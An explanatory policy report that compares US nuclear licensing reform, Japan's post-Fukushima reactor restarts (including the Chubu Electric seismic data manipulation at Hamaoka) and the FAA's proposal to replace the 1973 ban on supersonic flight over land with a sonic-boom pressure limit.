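| Executive Order 14300 (May 2025) | Sets licensing deadlines of 12 to 18 months and orders a rewrite of the NRC's rules | In force; most of the rewrite is still a proposal |
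| Part 53 | Offers an optional licensing route, based on risk analysis, for any type of reactor | In force since April 29, 2026 |
| Rule on earlier federal approvals | Lets the NRC draw on Energy and War Department approvals of test reactors | Final since October 2026 |
| Reactor pilot program | Lets the Energy Department authorize test reactors outside its own laboratories | Five reactors had started up by August 2026 |

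Part 53 comes closest to a performance standard. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as performance-based and open to any technology, so developers need not request exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors. In return, applicants must build robust risk models and show that their designs meet the safety criteria, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. NRC officials expect the rule to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Congress had asked for such a rule in 2019, so little of the credit belongs to the executive orders.

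The other changes are mostly about speed. The October rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the executive order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). In November the agency also limited its independent safety committee's work to new or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*). The main rewrite is much larger. The July proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and the changes proposed by September would cover existing plants as well as new ones (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

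Former regulators support faster licensing when they think it is safe. In June 2025 nine former commissioners wrote to Congress that it could drop the mandatory hearing for new reactors without compromising safety, which would save three to six months (Nuclear News, *Former NRC commissioners lend support to efforts to eliminate mandatory hearings*, 2025). Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, signed that letter. A month later, in *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, Burns and Ostendorff (2025) warned Congress, with the support of 27 former senior officials, that the executive orders put speed ahead of safety and that one serious accident could derail the expansion, as Three Mile Island had set the industry back for years.

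Their larger concern is the NRC's independence. Congress created the agency in the mid-1970s because its predecessor both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, thinks the ADVANCE Act's new wording for the NRC's mission brings that conflict back. In June 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson. The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the administration's first year, and three current officials told Camacho that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

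In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at will. In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Jud Mathews argues that accidents are now more likely unless the industry, insurers, courts and Congress make up for the NRC's lost independence. He writes that many companies have relied on a cautious regulator for so long that they no longer know how to do a serious risk analysis themselves.

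Independent review matters more for reactors than for some other technologies. Regulators can measure an aircraft's noise, but they can't measure an accident rate of one in a million years. They can only check a calculation, so a performance standard for reactors is only as strict as its reviewers. Part 53 could therefore work worse in practice than the old rules, even though its form is better.

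Early evidence should come from designs that another department has already approved. David Wright, a former NRC chairman, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" them, although another person familiar with the meeting disputes his account. Burns likes the later arrangement that lets NRC staff observe the other departments' reviews. He is waiting to see whether the NRC still uses its own judgment when those designs reach it.

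### What the gap did to construction

Georgia Power and its partners received permission in 2012 to build two AP1000s at Vogtle. They expected to spend about $14 billion and to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost more than $30 billion and began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. No American company had begun building a reactor since the 1970s, and workers had to learn nuclear quality rules on the job. Construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design, and a factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and that summer two utilities in South Carolina abandoned another pair of AP1000s after spending about $9 billion.

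The gap was not the only cause. Vogtle's first two units, built while the industry was still busy, rose in cost from an estimated $660 million to almost $9 billion. China had been building reactors steadily, yet its first AP1000 took more than nine years, only slightly less than the ten-plus years for the first one at Vogtle. Much of the delay probably came from building a new design for the first time. The effect of the gap is clearer in later projects. By the time the second AP1000 at Vogtle started up, China had begun several more reactors based on the design, and no American utility had ordered another.

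The Natrium project in Kemmerer has run into similar problems. Russia was the only commercial supplier of the enriched uranium it needs, and the war in Ukraine cut off that supply and delayed the project by at least two years. Key equipment will come from South Korea, and a Spanish firm will work on the reactor's enclosure, according to World Nuclear News' *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium components* (2026).

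Construction officially began in April 2026. In September the lead contractor, Bechtel, left after it and TerraPower failed to agree on terms for the next phase. Meadows (2026) reports in *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* that TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October. Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* that the company still expects to start the plant in 2031.

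Nuclear power is therefore returning slowly. American nuclear capacity roughly doubled between 1979 and 1990, to 100 gigawatts, growing by about 4.5 gigawatts a year. In the two decades since the NRC first certified the AP1000, new designs have added 2.2 gigawatts. Meta has an agreement for up to eight Natrium reactors between 2032 and 2035, which would add about 0.7 gigawatts a year if TerraPower delivered all of them on time. The administration wants to quadruple capacity by 2050, which would take more than 12 gigawatts a year. Growth at that rate would be a sudden return, but nothing under construction suggests that the industry can manage it.

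Small test reactors have come back much faster. The Department of Energy chose 11 projects for its pilot program in August 2025 and wanted three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Four did so by that date and a fifth by early August, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Oklo, one of the companies, built a working reactor on an empty site in less than a year. These reactors are still far from being power stations, and the Department of Energy (2026) described the fourth as a zero-power demonstration.

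Still, the pilot program is fair evidence for people who blame regulation, because where permission was the main obstacle, removing it brought results within a year. But a power station also needs fuel, heavy components, trained workers and a customer, and an executive order can't supply those quickly. PacifiCorp, an early backer of the Kemmerer plant, had not announced a contract to buy its electricity when construction began, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

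### Whether the gap made reactors safer

The lack of orders stopped construction but not research. Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP600, the AP1000's smaller forerunner, in June 1992, according to the NRC. The pressure for a safer design came largely from Three Mile Island. In 1985 the NRC concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk, but it expected new designs to do better in severe accidents. In its AP1000 review, the NRC added that building in safety features at the design stage costs much less than modifying a finished plant. A new generation of reactors was therefore a good opportunity to improve safety, with or without a long gap before it.

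The gap may still have pushed Westinghouse toward passive cooling, since utilities no longer wanted the familiar plants and the company had good reason to offer something simpler. But Japan obtained a design with a similar estimated risk without such a gap. Its utilities kept ordering reactors through the 1980s and 1990s, and the first Advanced Boiling Water Reactor started there in 1996, about 27 years before the first new reactor at Vogtle. The 2011 hearing exhibit lists that reactor's core damage frequency as 0.2 per million reactor-years, lower than the AP1000's 0.51, although it relies mainly on pumps and diesel generators. The comparison may favor the Japanese design too much, because a flood that disables diesel generators, as at Fukushima, is much less of a threat to a passive plant.

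Countries that kept building also got the passive and unusual designs earlier. China was running AP1000s almost five years before Georgia was, though it bought the design from Westinghouse and so benefited from American research. It has also run a commercial gas-cooled reactor with pebble-shaped fuel since December 2023. The NRC approved construction of a similar type, the Xe-100, only in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*).

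The most important safety evidence for Natrium predates most of the gap. In 1986, a test in Idaho showed that a sodium reactor could shut itself down. Congress ended the Idaho program in 1994. TerraPower received its permit forty years after the test, when few of the engineers who had run the Idaho reactor were still working.

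## Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, an Advanced Boiling Water Reactor that started up in 1996, stopped in March 2012 and did not run again until January 2026. It has the same core, pumps and containment as before the shutdown. Japan's other returning reactors are also old. Their owners have added walls, generators and vents, but have not replaced the reactors with designs that use passive cooling. Any gain in safety therefore comes from what a new regulator required, not from a new kind of reactor.

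### What failed in March 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators took over the cooling. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 meters high reached the plant, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. TEPCO had prepared for a wave of about 6 meters. The water flooded the basements that held most of the generators and switchboards and some of the batteries. Operators could no longer remove the decay heat, and all three cores melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew up three buildings, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

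An old reactor could survive the same wave if its equipment stood high enough. Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima Daiichi survived because one air-cooled generator kept working. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicenter, but its owner had built it almost 15 meters above the sea, and it shut down safely. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of up to 15.7 meters could reach Fukushima Daiichi. Managers asked for more study and built no new defenses, and the company did not tell the regulator about the figure until four days before the accident.

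### A shutdown without a ban

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, which supplied about 30% of its electricity, and within 14 months of the accident none was running, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Parliament never banned nuclear power, but Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the government and the governors of the host prefectures would not let them restart. Only Hamaoka, a plant in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, closed early, at the prime minister's request. Two reactors at Ohi ran from July 2012 to September 2013. After that Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

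The old regulator belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and preparing for a severe accident was largely voluntary. Parliament's inquiry called the accident man-made and concluded that the companies had captured their regulators. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old agency. It is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. It can apply new standards to existing reactors and stop any that fall short.

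### The 2013 standards

New standards from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) came into force in July 2013. An operator must study the faults near its plant and treat a fault as active if it may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years, or in the past 400,000 where the evidence is unclear. It then calculates a standard ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. No building that matters for safety may stand on an active fault. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

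The operator must estimate the highest tsunami it can reasonably expect and keep the water out with walls and watertight doors. Onagawa's wall now rises 29 meters above sea level. A plant also needs two independent power lines, generators with fuel for seven days, batteries that last 24 hours, and pump and generator trucks parked on high ground.

Two more requirements cover what happens if all of this fails. A filtered vent lets operators release steam from an overpressurized containment while trapping most of the radioactive cesium. Boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima, needed one before they could restart, while pressurized water reactors got extra time because their containments are larger. Each plant also needs an anti-terrorism facility with a second control room and cooling equipment, far enough from the originals that an aircraft crash could not destroy both. Operators have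 five years to finish it after the NRA approves their detailed construction plans. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline at Sendai 1 and had to stop the reactor in March 2020.

The earthquake and tsunami rules resemble performance standards, while the rules on the vent and the second control room prescribe equipment. The earthquake rule's weak point is that the owner calculates how much shaking the plant must withstand.

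### Permission, consent and the courts

Before a reactor can restart, the NRA reviews the plant's basic design, including the ground motion and tsunami height it is designed to withstand. The NRA then approves the detailed construction plans and operating rules, and inspects the finished work. Utilities also do not restart a reactor without the consent of the governor and the host town. No statute requires this consent, but utilities have safety agreements with local governments.

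Residents can sue at any stage. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu ordered two reactors at Takahama to stop, although the NRA had approved both. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 over the risk from a volcano about 130 kilometers away. Later rulings lifted both orders.

| Date | Reactors restarted | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2015 | Sendai 1 and 2 | 2 |
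| 2016 | Takahama 3 and 4, Ikata 3 | 5 |
| March to June 2018 | Ohi 3 and 4, Genkai 3 and 4 | 9 |
| June 2021 | Mihama 3 | 10 |
| July to September 2023 | Takahama 1 and 2 | 12 |
| October to December 2024 | Onagawa 2, Shimane 2 | 14 |
| January 2026 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 15 |

Since August 2015, Japan has restarted about 1.3 reactors a year, close to the rate of about 1.2 a year at which its fleet grew between 1966 and 2011. That is slow for idle reactors, which should be about the easiest kind of overhang to release because they are already built. The first nine restarts were faster, at about three a year. All nine were pressurized water reactors, which needed fewer changes before restarting.

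Not all 15 run at once. In September 2026 the NRA counted 11 reactors in operation, 20 offline and more than 20 being dismantled, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026). Nuclear output was 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little over a third of its 2010 level. The consultancy GlobalData expects output to reach only 123 terawatt-hours by 2035, according to Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026).

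### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has seven reactors and is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. It belongs to TEPCO, so its return was the hardest test of public trust. The NRA approved the basic design of Units 6 and 7 in December 2017. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room. Inspectors then learned that intruder detectors had been broken at many points around the site, some for more than a month without a proper substitute. The NRA gave this failure its worst rating, and in April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible.

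The NRA's order keeping TEPCO's reactors in Niigata shut lasted until December 2023, and the governor did not agree to a restart until November 2025. The NRA kept the reactors shut because of how TEPCO ran the site. It had found no new faults in the reactors themselves during those years, so a review of the design alone would have missed the problem.

TEPCO started Unit 6 on January 21, 2026, a day late because a control rod alarm had failed to sound in a test. Within hours another alarm went off in the equipment that moves the rods, and TEPCO shut the reactor down. Engineers traced the second alarm to an oversensitive setting and restarted the reactor on February 9. Neither fault was dangerous in itself, and stopping was the cautious choice. But TEPCO had not operated a reactor for almost 14 years, and faults like these are easier to find in a plant that is running. *Japan's Nuclear Revival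 Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that in November TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at the same plant because of a construction problem.

### The seismic data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka. In January 2026 it admitted that it had misled the NRA about how it chose its earthquake figures. The NRA's order of January 14, *Collection of Reports under Article 67, Paragraph 1* (2026), required the company to report the facts by the end of March.

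Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) describes the manipulation step by step. One way to predict the shaking from a large earthquake is to add up many small simulated ones, using random numbers for details of the rupture that nobody can know, so different random numbers produce different waves. Chubu told the NRA that it calculated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to their average.

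From 2012 at the latest, staff instead calculated many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, and picked the set whose representative wave they liked. From 2018 they also put all the waves, for example 2,000, into a spreadsheet, filtered out those that exceeded the design curve, and chose a suitable one. They then picked 19 others so that the chosen wave would be the closest to the average.

The second method can produce a much lower representative wave than the first, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a single number describes each wave, and the numbers follow a bell curve. In a set of 20 waves, the one closest to the set's average is usually near the true average, so even the lowest representative from 100 sets lies only about 0.6 standard deviations below the true average. With the second method, someone with 2,000 waves to choose from can take one about 2.5 standard deviations below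 the true average, add ten lower waves and nine higher ones, and present it as typical. Real waves differ at many frequencies and in three directions, so these figures don't apply directly to Hamaoka. As of March, Chubu had not yet worked out what an honest calculation would have given.

Contractors' documents confirmed that the first method was used in at least 105 of 225 cases. Staff remembered using the second method in 80 cases, but the documents confirmed only three of these. In 77 cases, investigators could not tell from the documents whether either method had been used. In September, a panel of outside lawyers found misconduct in at least 208 of the 225 cases and could not judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

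The second method followed a May 2018 demand from the NRA that Chubu include a fault near the plant and assume that earthquakes there begin closer to the surface than the company had proposed. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, guesses that Chubu's staff wanted to avoid a result far above the 1,200 gal already set for the site. Kamisawa writes for an anti-nuclear group, but Chubu's account of the filtering fits the guess.

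Colleagues in the same department objected repeatedly from August 2018, and nobody corrected the documents. The NRA accepted the ground motion estimate in September 2023, nine years after the first application. It learned of the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025, according to NDTV, and opened an inquiry that May. At the fourth meeting, on October 30, its staff asked to see the contractors' original reports. Chubu confessed seven weeks later. Someone at the company overwrote data after the inquiry began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

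On September 14 Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications, though it intends to apply again, and that its president and chairman would resign. The NRA's staff have rated the violation at the most serious of four levels, and Japanese media expect a penalty by the end of the year, according to Zhang (2026), in *Seismic data fraud at a Japanese nuclear plant rated "most serious"*.

### Checking an operator's own figures

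A reviewer who read only Chubu's submission could not have caught this, however carefully they read it. All 20 waves came from real calculations, and the chosen one was closest to their average. The deception was that Chubu left out other waves. A second calculation, using random numbers that Chubu did not choose, would probably have exposed it.

The NRA has so far refused to run its own cross-checks. On November 24 the lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi urged it in parliament to start running them, saying they were what Chubu had feared most. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, answered that it would not, but that it was considering a rule requiring operators to keep important data traceable. Tatsumi replied that, according to the panel's report, cross-checks would have prevented some of the misconduct. *The NRA Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper Shimbun Akahata,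 describes the exchange. Traceable data would help only if someone looks at it. Chubu's contractors had recorded the first method in their reports for years before the NRA asked to see them.

The panel also criticized the NRA, writing that its reviews can become excessively cautious and that no third party checks them, according to J-CAST News' *Chubu Electric's Seismic Data Problem* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about nine-year reviews, but it is a poor excuse for hiding how a figure was chosen. Hamaoka never restarted, so the fraud is no direct evidence that any running reactor is unsafe. It does weaken confidence in the other approvals, because the NRA passed Chubu's figure under the same system.

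### What the shutdown cost

Utilities replaced most of the lost nuclear power with imported gas, oil and coal. The government estimated the extra fuel bill at about 3.6 trillion yen (roughly $36 billion at the time) in fiscal 2013. Between 2010 and 2014, electricity prices rose by about a quarter for households and by almost 40% for industry. High oil prices and a weaker yen caused some of that increase.

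Higher electricity prices probably also killed people. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that where prices rose more, people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. This amounted to at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found more deaths on very hot days where the government had set stricter targets for saving electricity, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

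Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) made a much larger estimate, that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. This overstates the deaths caused by Japan's shutdown because it compares what happened with an ambitious climate policy and includes Germany.

The shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of a second accident. Fukushima was Japan's one disaster in about 1,500 reactor-years up to 2011. At that rate, the 50 remaining reactors would have had about a 13% chance of another in four years of running. Officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of the disaster, largely among older evacuees, and the government puts the accident's cost at 23.4 trillion yen. A 13% chance of the same losses equals an expected loss of about 300 lives and 3 trillion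 yen, and that sum is less than the cost of one year's extra fuel. A second accident would have had to kill almost 10,000 people for the expected deaths to match even the 1,280 in the 21 cities.

That could have happened. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission sketched a worst case in which people might have had to leave Tokyo. But the 13% is also based on the assumption that operators would have fixed nothing, although they were buying mobile generators and pumps within weeks of the accident. On these rough numbers, keeping the whole fleet idle for years probably did more harm than it prevented. This isn't an argument against the standards themselves, because the NRA could have phased them in while some reactors ran.

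### Whether the shutdown made the plants safer

The restarted reactors are very likely safer per unit of electricity than they were in 2010, because a flood would now have to get past several defenses before it stopped the cooling. Their operating record is too short to confirm this. They have run for about 100 reactor-years since 2015, and even the worldwide historical rate would mean only about 0.03 large meltdowns in that time.

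Most of the equipment could have been installed without a shutdown. Sweden and France fitted filtered vents in the 1980s and 1990s, and American utilities bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima while their reactors kept running. The shutdown probably made stricter rules easier to impose and keep. In 2013 the American commissioners rejected their staff's advice to require filters on reactors like those at Fukushima, and in 2019 they dropped a plan to require protection against newly calculated floods and earthquakes. The NRA had more leverage because a Japanese utility earned nothing from an idle reactor until it complied.

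That leverage also gave utilities a reason to cheat. Managers at Hamaoka had made an early restart a central business goal, and ABC News reports that they harshly reprimanded the permit team over delays. The panel thought this pressure might have led the staff to manipulate the data.

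## Supersonic aircraft after the 1973 ban

The United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land since 1973. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now wants to replace that ban with a limit on the boom that reaches the ground. The harm at stake is mostly noise, which anyone with a microphone can measure. That makes it much easier to check than how hard the ground might shake, for which Japan's nuclear regulator relied on a utility's own calculation. No supersonic airliner has returned to service yet.

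### How a sonic boom forms

An aircraft pushes air aside, creating pressure waves that travel at the speed of sound. Above that speed, known as Mach 1, the aircraft outruns these waves, and they pile up into shock waves, which are almost instantaneous jumps in pressure. Different parts of the aircraft produce separate shock waves. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban, these merge on the way down into one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a crack like thunder.

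An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies supersonically, not only when it passes Mach 1, so a coast-to-coast supersonic flight would disturb people along the whole route. Accelerating past Mach 1 or turning steeply can also concentrate the waves into a brief, louder "focus boom". Some of the sound travels up to the high atmosphere, bends back down and reaches the ground far from the flight path. These secondary booms are much quieter, and people may notice them only as a vibration indoors.

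Overpressure measures how far a boom pushes air pressure above normal, in pounds per square foot (psf). Loudness, in decibels, measures how strong a sound seems to a listener, which depends on how much and how suddenly the pressure changes. In an ordinary boom, the pressure jumps within about 3 to 6 milliseconds. If it rose to the same peak more slowly, people would hear a dull thud instead of a crack.

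The FAA's proposed limit, 0.11 psf, or about one part in 19,000 of normal air pressure, shows how much the two measures can differ. The FAA chose it to allow waves that NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, described as a low rumble at the level of background street noise. Yet it comes to a high peak, about 108 decibels, on a scale that makes no allowance for human hearing.

### Why the FAA banned a speed

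In the 1960s and 1970s the FAA tested how sonic booms affected the public, and the backlash led to the ban. The magazine Aerospace America mentions complaints about both damage and annoyance from tests with military aircraft. The FAA adopted the rule in March 1973 because researchers could not say how much boom people would accept, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms in flight. The FAA explained that it did not object to speed itself, but the rule barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the country, however quiet they were.

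The ban restricted use but allowed research to continue. The FAA expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it offered special authorizations for test flights partly so that someone could show this. It has issued only four, for the private spaceplane SpaceShipOne in 2003, a Gulfstream business jet in 2010, and test aircraft from the companies Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus in 2026. Boom waited more than a year for permission to make up to 20 flights at an Air Force base, according to DLA Piper's *FAA adopts Air Force categorical exclusion for high-altitude supersonic flight testing* (2026).

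Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, could still fly to American airports under the ban. It could cross the Atlantic at full speed as long as it slowed down before it reached land. But secondary booms from aircraft still out at sea reached the coast, and in 1978 the FAA required crews to prevent them. The same rule set limits on takeoff and landing noise for later supersonic aircraft but exempted the existing Concordes.

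High costs and a crash in 2000 also hurt Concorde. The ban had nothing to do with the crash, but it probably added to the costs. An airliner that can't use its speed over land has fewer profitable routes, so fewer are sold to cover the cost of designing it. But the ban never applied over the open ocean, and no airline has flown a successor to Concorde there, so noise rules alone can't explain why supersonic travel ended.

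### Shaping the aircraft

A sonic boom is loud largely because separate shock waves from the aircraft merge. Engineers shape a low-boom aircraft to keep the shock waves apart on the way down, so the pressure on the ground changes in smaller steps.

NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft that Lockheed Martin built, is the main test of this idea. NASA hopes people will hear a "sonic thump", which Aerospace America compares to a car door shutting about 20 feet away. *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that the X-59 first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude NASA designed its mission for, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026).

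That flight did not settle how loud the X-59 is, because an F-15 flying alongside made its own boom and masked the X-59's sound, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026). The X-59 had made more than 40 flights by the end of October (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026), and NASA took ownership of it on November 18 (D'Urso, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*, 2026). But Ryan (2026), in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, describes it as still moving toward acoustic validation. The car-door comparison is therefore a design goal that NASA has yet to confirm with measurements on the ground.

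NASA also wants to learn how communities react to quieter booms, so that regulators can base a noise limit on those reactions. It is uncertain whether the same approach would work for an airliner, which would be much heavier than the X-59. Heavier aircraft generally make stronger booms because their wings have to push harder on the air. The weather between the aircraft and the ground also affects whether the shock waves merge. The FAA thinks low-boom design needs more research before anyone can judge whether it is viable for commercial aircraft.

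### Letting the atmosphere bend the boom

Mach cutoff doesn't require a specially shaped aircraft. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, and the air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising height. As a shock wave slants downward, its lower part enters warmer air and gets ahead of the upper part, which bends the wave upward. If the aircraft isn't flying too fast, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground, and people below hear only a faint rumble.

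NASA demonstrated Mach cutoff in its Farfield Investigation of No-boom Thresholds research project. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, then demonstrated it on February 10, 2025, with its experimental XB-1 aircraft. Boom is developing an autopilot mode that would keep an aircraft at the right speed and altitude for Mach cutoff.

But Mach cutoff works only at modest speeds. A shock wave keeps pace with the aircraft that makes it, so in still air it reaches the ground only if the aircraft is flying faster than sound travels near the ground. *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the proposal, puts the speed of sound at roughly 770 mph and ordinary airliners at 550 to 600 mph. At cruising height, where the air might be at −55°C, sound travels at only about 660 mph, so an aircraft doing 770 mph there is flying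 at about Mach 1.16. A headwind at that height would allow a higher Mach number, but the speed over the ground would stay about the same.

The table applies these speeds to a flight of 2,500 miles, roughly the width of the United States, and leaves out the time spent climbing and descending.

| Way of flying | Speed | Time for 2,500 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary airliner | about 575 mph | 4 hours 20 minutes |
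| Mach cutoff, at its upper limit | about 770 mph | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| Mach 1.4, as the X-59 has flown | about 925 mph | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Mach cutoff would therefore save a little over an hour at best, and an operator would have to fly somewhat below the limit to leave a margin for error. Boom plans to fly much faster over the sea. *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America* (Funk, 2026) gives a New York to London time of 3 hours 40 minutes for Overture, Boom's planned airliner. That requires an average speed of about 940 mph, far too fast for Mach cutoff, so Overture would still make sonic booms over the Atlantic, as Concorde did.

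The weather is the other difficulty. NASA's computer model, PCBoom, predicts well when Mach cutoff will work if the actual state of the atmosphere is known. NASA measured the air near the test site for its own flights, but an airline would have to rely on forecasts for a whole route, allow for high ground, and perhaps monitor the wind in flight. A wave that bends upward can also return to the ground far away as a secondary boom, so people may still hear it even if the flight path is quiet.

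### A pressure limit in place of a speed limit

The FAA announced its proposal on June 30, 2026 and published it two days later. An operator could fly faster than Mach 1 over land if its sonic booms, both those that travel straight down and secondary booms, stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. It would first have to show the FAA that it could meet this limit, by measurement, modeling or another approved method, and explain how it would stay within the limit in daily service. After that, it would not need permission for each flight or route.

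This is an almost pure performance standard, since operators could choose even how to prove that they had met the limit. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land*, see it as part of a trend, because the FAA has recently written similar rules for drones and small aircraft. They warn that operators may get frustrated if the FAA keeps sending their methods back for changes.

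The FAA used NASA's Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England to set the limit at the level where Mach cutoff had worked and people could not hear the secondary booms. It did not base the limit on what people find tolerable because it still lacks the data. The same lack of data was one of its reasons for banning supersonic flight in 1973. For 53 years, the ban kept the public from hearing civil booms, so researchers could not learn from ordinary service which booms people would accept.

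In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard within 180 days. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as December 3, 2025. Final standards were not due until June 6, 2027, 18 months later. The order therefore set a date for repeal before any standard existed. The FAA's first draft came almost seven months after the December deadline. The delay was probably fortunate, because repealing the ban on time without a finished noise limit would have left people on the ground with less protection than the ban gave them.

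The public comment period closed on August 17, and 488 comments had appeared a week later. On August 24 the FAA adopted an Air Force exemption that lets the FAA approve most high-altitude test flights without a separate environmental study. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The 1973 ban still applies, and the FAA aims to finish its rule by mid-2027.

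### Objections to the proposal

Researchers disagree about whether overpressure is the right thing to limit. William Crossley, an aeronautics professor at Purdue University, told Aerospace America that a simple pressure level can't show how annoying the flights will be. He suggested a noise standard in decibels, adjusted for human hearing. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics professor at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the proposed limit will probably protect the public until better data arrive. He considers it particularly important that the limit covers secondary booms.

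Both can be right. At 0.11 psf, the limit is low enough that the choice of metric may matter little to people on the ground, but it matters more to designers. A low-boom aircraft might exceed the limit with a pressure rise so slow that people hardly notice it, and the FAA would still bar it. The rule doesn't prescribe a method, but the FAA set the limit to suit Mach cutoff, which it expects the first operators to use. An international limit for low-boom aircraft isn't due until 2031.

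The proposal also leaves out focus booms because, the FAA says, they are brief, affect small areas, and become milder if pilots accelerate and turn gently. That is reasonable for an occasional flight, but on a busy route aircraft might accelerate over the same area every day, and the people living there would hear the booms repeatedly. The FAA is also considering whether to approve only how an operator demonstrates compliance, and not how it will comply in service. This would weaken the rule because Mach cutoff depends on the weather, and a successful demonstration in good weather proves little about winter flights.

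A boom limit does nothing for people who live near airports. The FAA said in 2008 that future supersonic airliners should meet the same takeoff and landing noise limits as ordinary ones, and it plans a separate rule for this. In June it promised a draft by the end of 2026. AAAE's *Regulatory Alert* singled out that draft as the part of interest to airports. A committee of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation body, endorsed an international standard in February 2025. The FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify a supersonic airliner before its airport rule exists, but if someone did, it would write noise limits for that particular aircraft. An airliner is therefore unlikely to enter service without an airport noise limit, though the limit could still be lax.

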